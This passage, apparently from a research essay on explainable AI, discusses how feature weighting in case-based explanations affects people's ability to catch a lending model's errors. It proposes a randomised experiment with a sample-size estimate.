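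Users might not notice whether the search weighted all features equally, because people apply their own weights once they see the cases. In Chen and colleagues' study, one participant judged similarity mainly by working hours and education. Another rejected a case presented as similar because they thought the difference between an associate's and a bachelor's degree mattered at that age. A loan officer can likewise ignore an irrelevant difference between two applicants, but can't consider a better match that the search failed to return.

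It is also unclear whether people need to know how the search works. Gates and colleagues came closest to testing this. Some of their participants answered the system's questions one at a time as it narrowed down the cases, while others filled in a form. The first group saw more of the search, but this made no significant difference to their ratings. The study did not test the effect of telling people how the features are weighted, for example that age counts as much as missed payments.

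An experiment on lending could settle much of this:

1. Train a model and choose applications for which equal weights and the model's weights return different cases. The researchers should report how common such applications are, since the choice of weights can't matter for the rest.
2. Assign people at random to see equally weighted cases, cases found with the model's weights, or no cases. Everyone sees the model's prediction, and the two groups with cases see the same number of them in the same layout, with the true outcome and the model's prediction for each.
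3. Tell half of each group with cases how the search weighted the features.
4. Ask everyone to predict whether each applicant repaid, and score the answers separately for right and wrong model predictions.
5. Ask them to predict the model's output for new applicants who don't closely resemble the earlier ones.
6. Collect ratings last, so that they don't influence the decisions.

Suppose people catch 35% of the model's errors when similar cases are chosen using the model's own feature weights, and 45% when all features are weighted equally. If each person judges eight wrong predictions, and the correlation between any two of a person's answers is 0.1, a study would need about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting whether disclosure changes that difference by 10 percentage points would take about four times as many people.

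The researchers could also repeat the experiment with a model built to ignore missed payments, to test whether equally weighted cases make that fault easier to notice. Cases found with the model's weights should help people predict what the model will do next. A first version of the experiment could use people recruited online, but loan officers should take part before a lender relies on the result, because they already have views about which differences between applicants matter.
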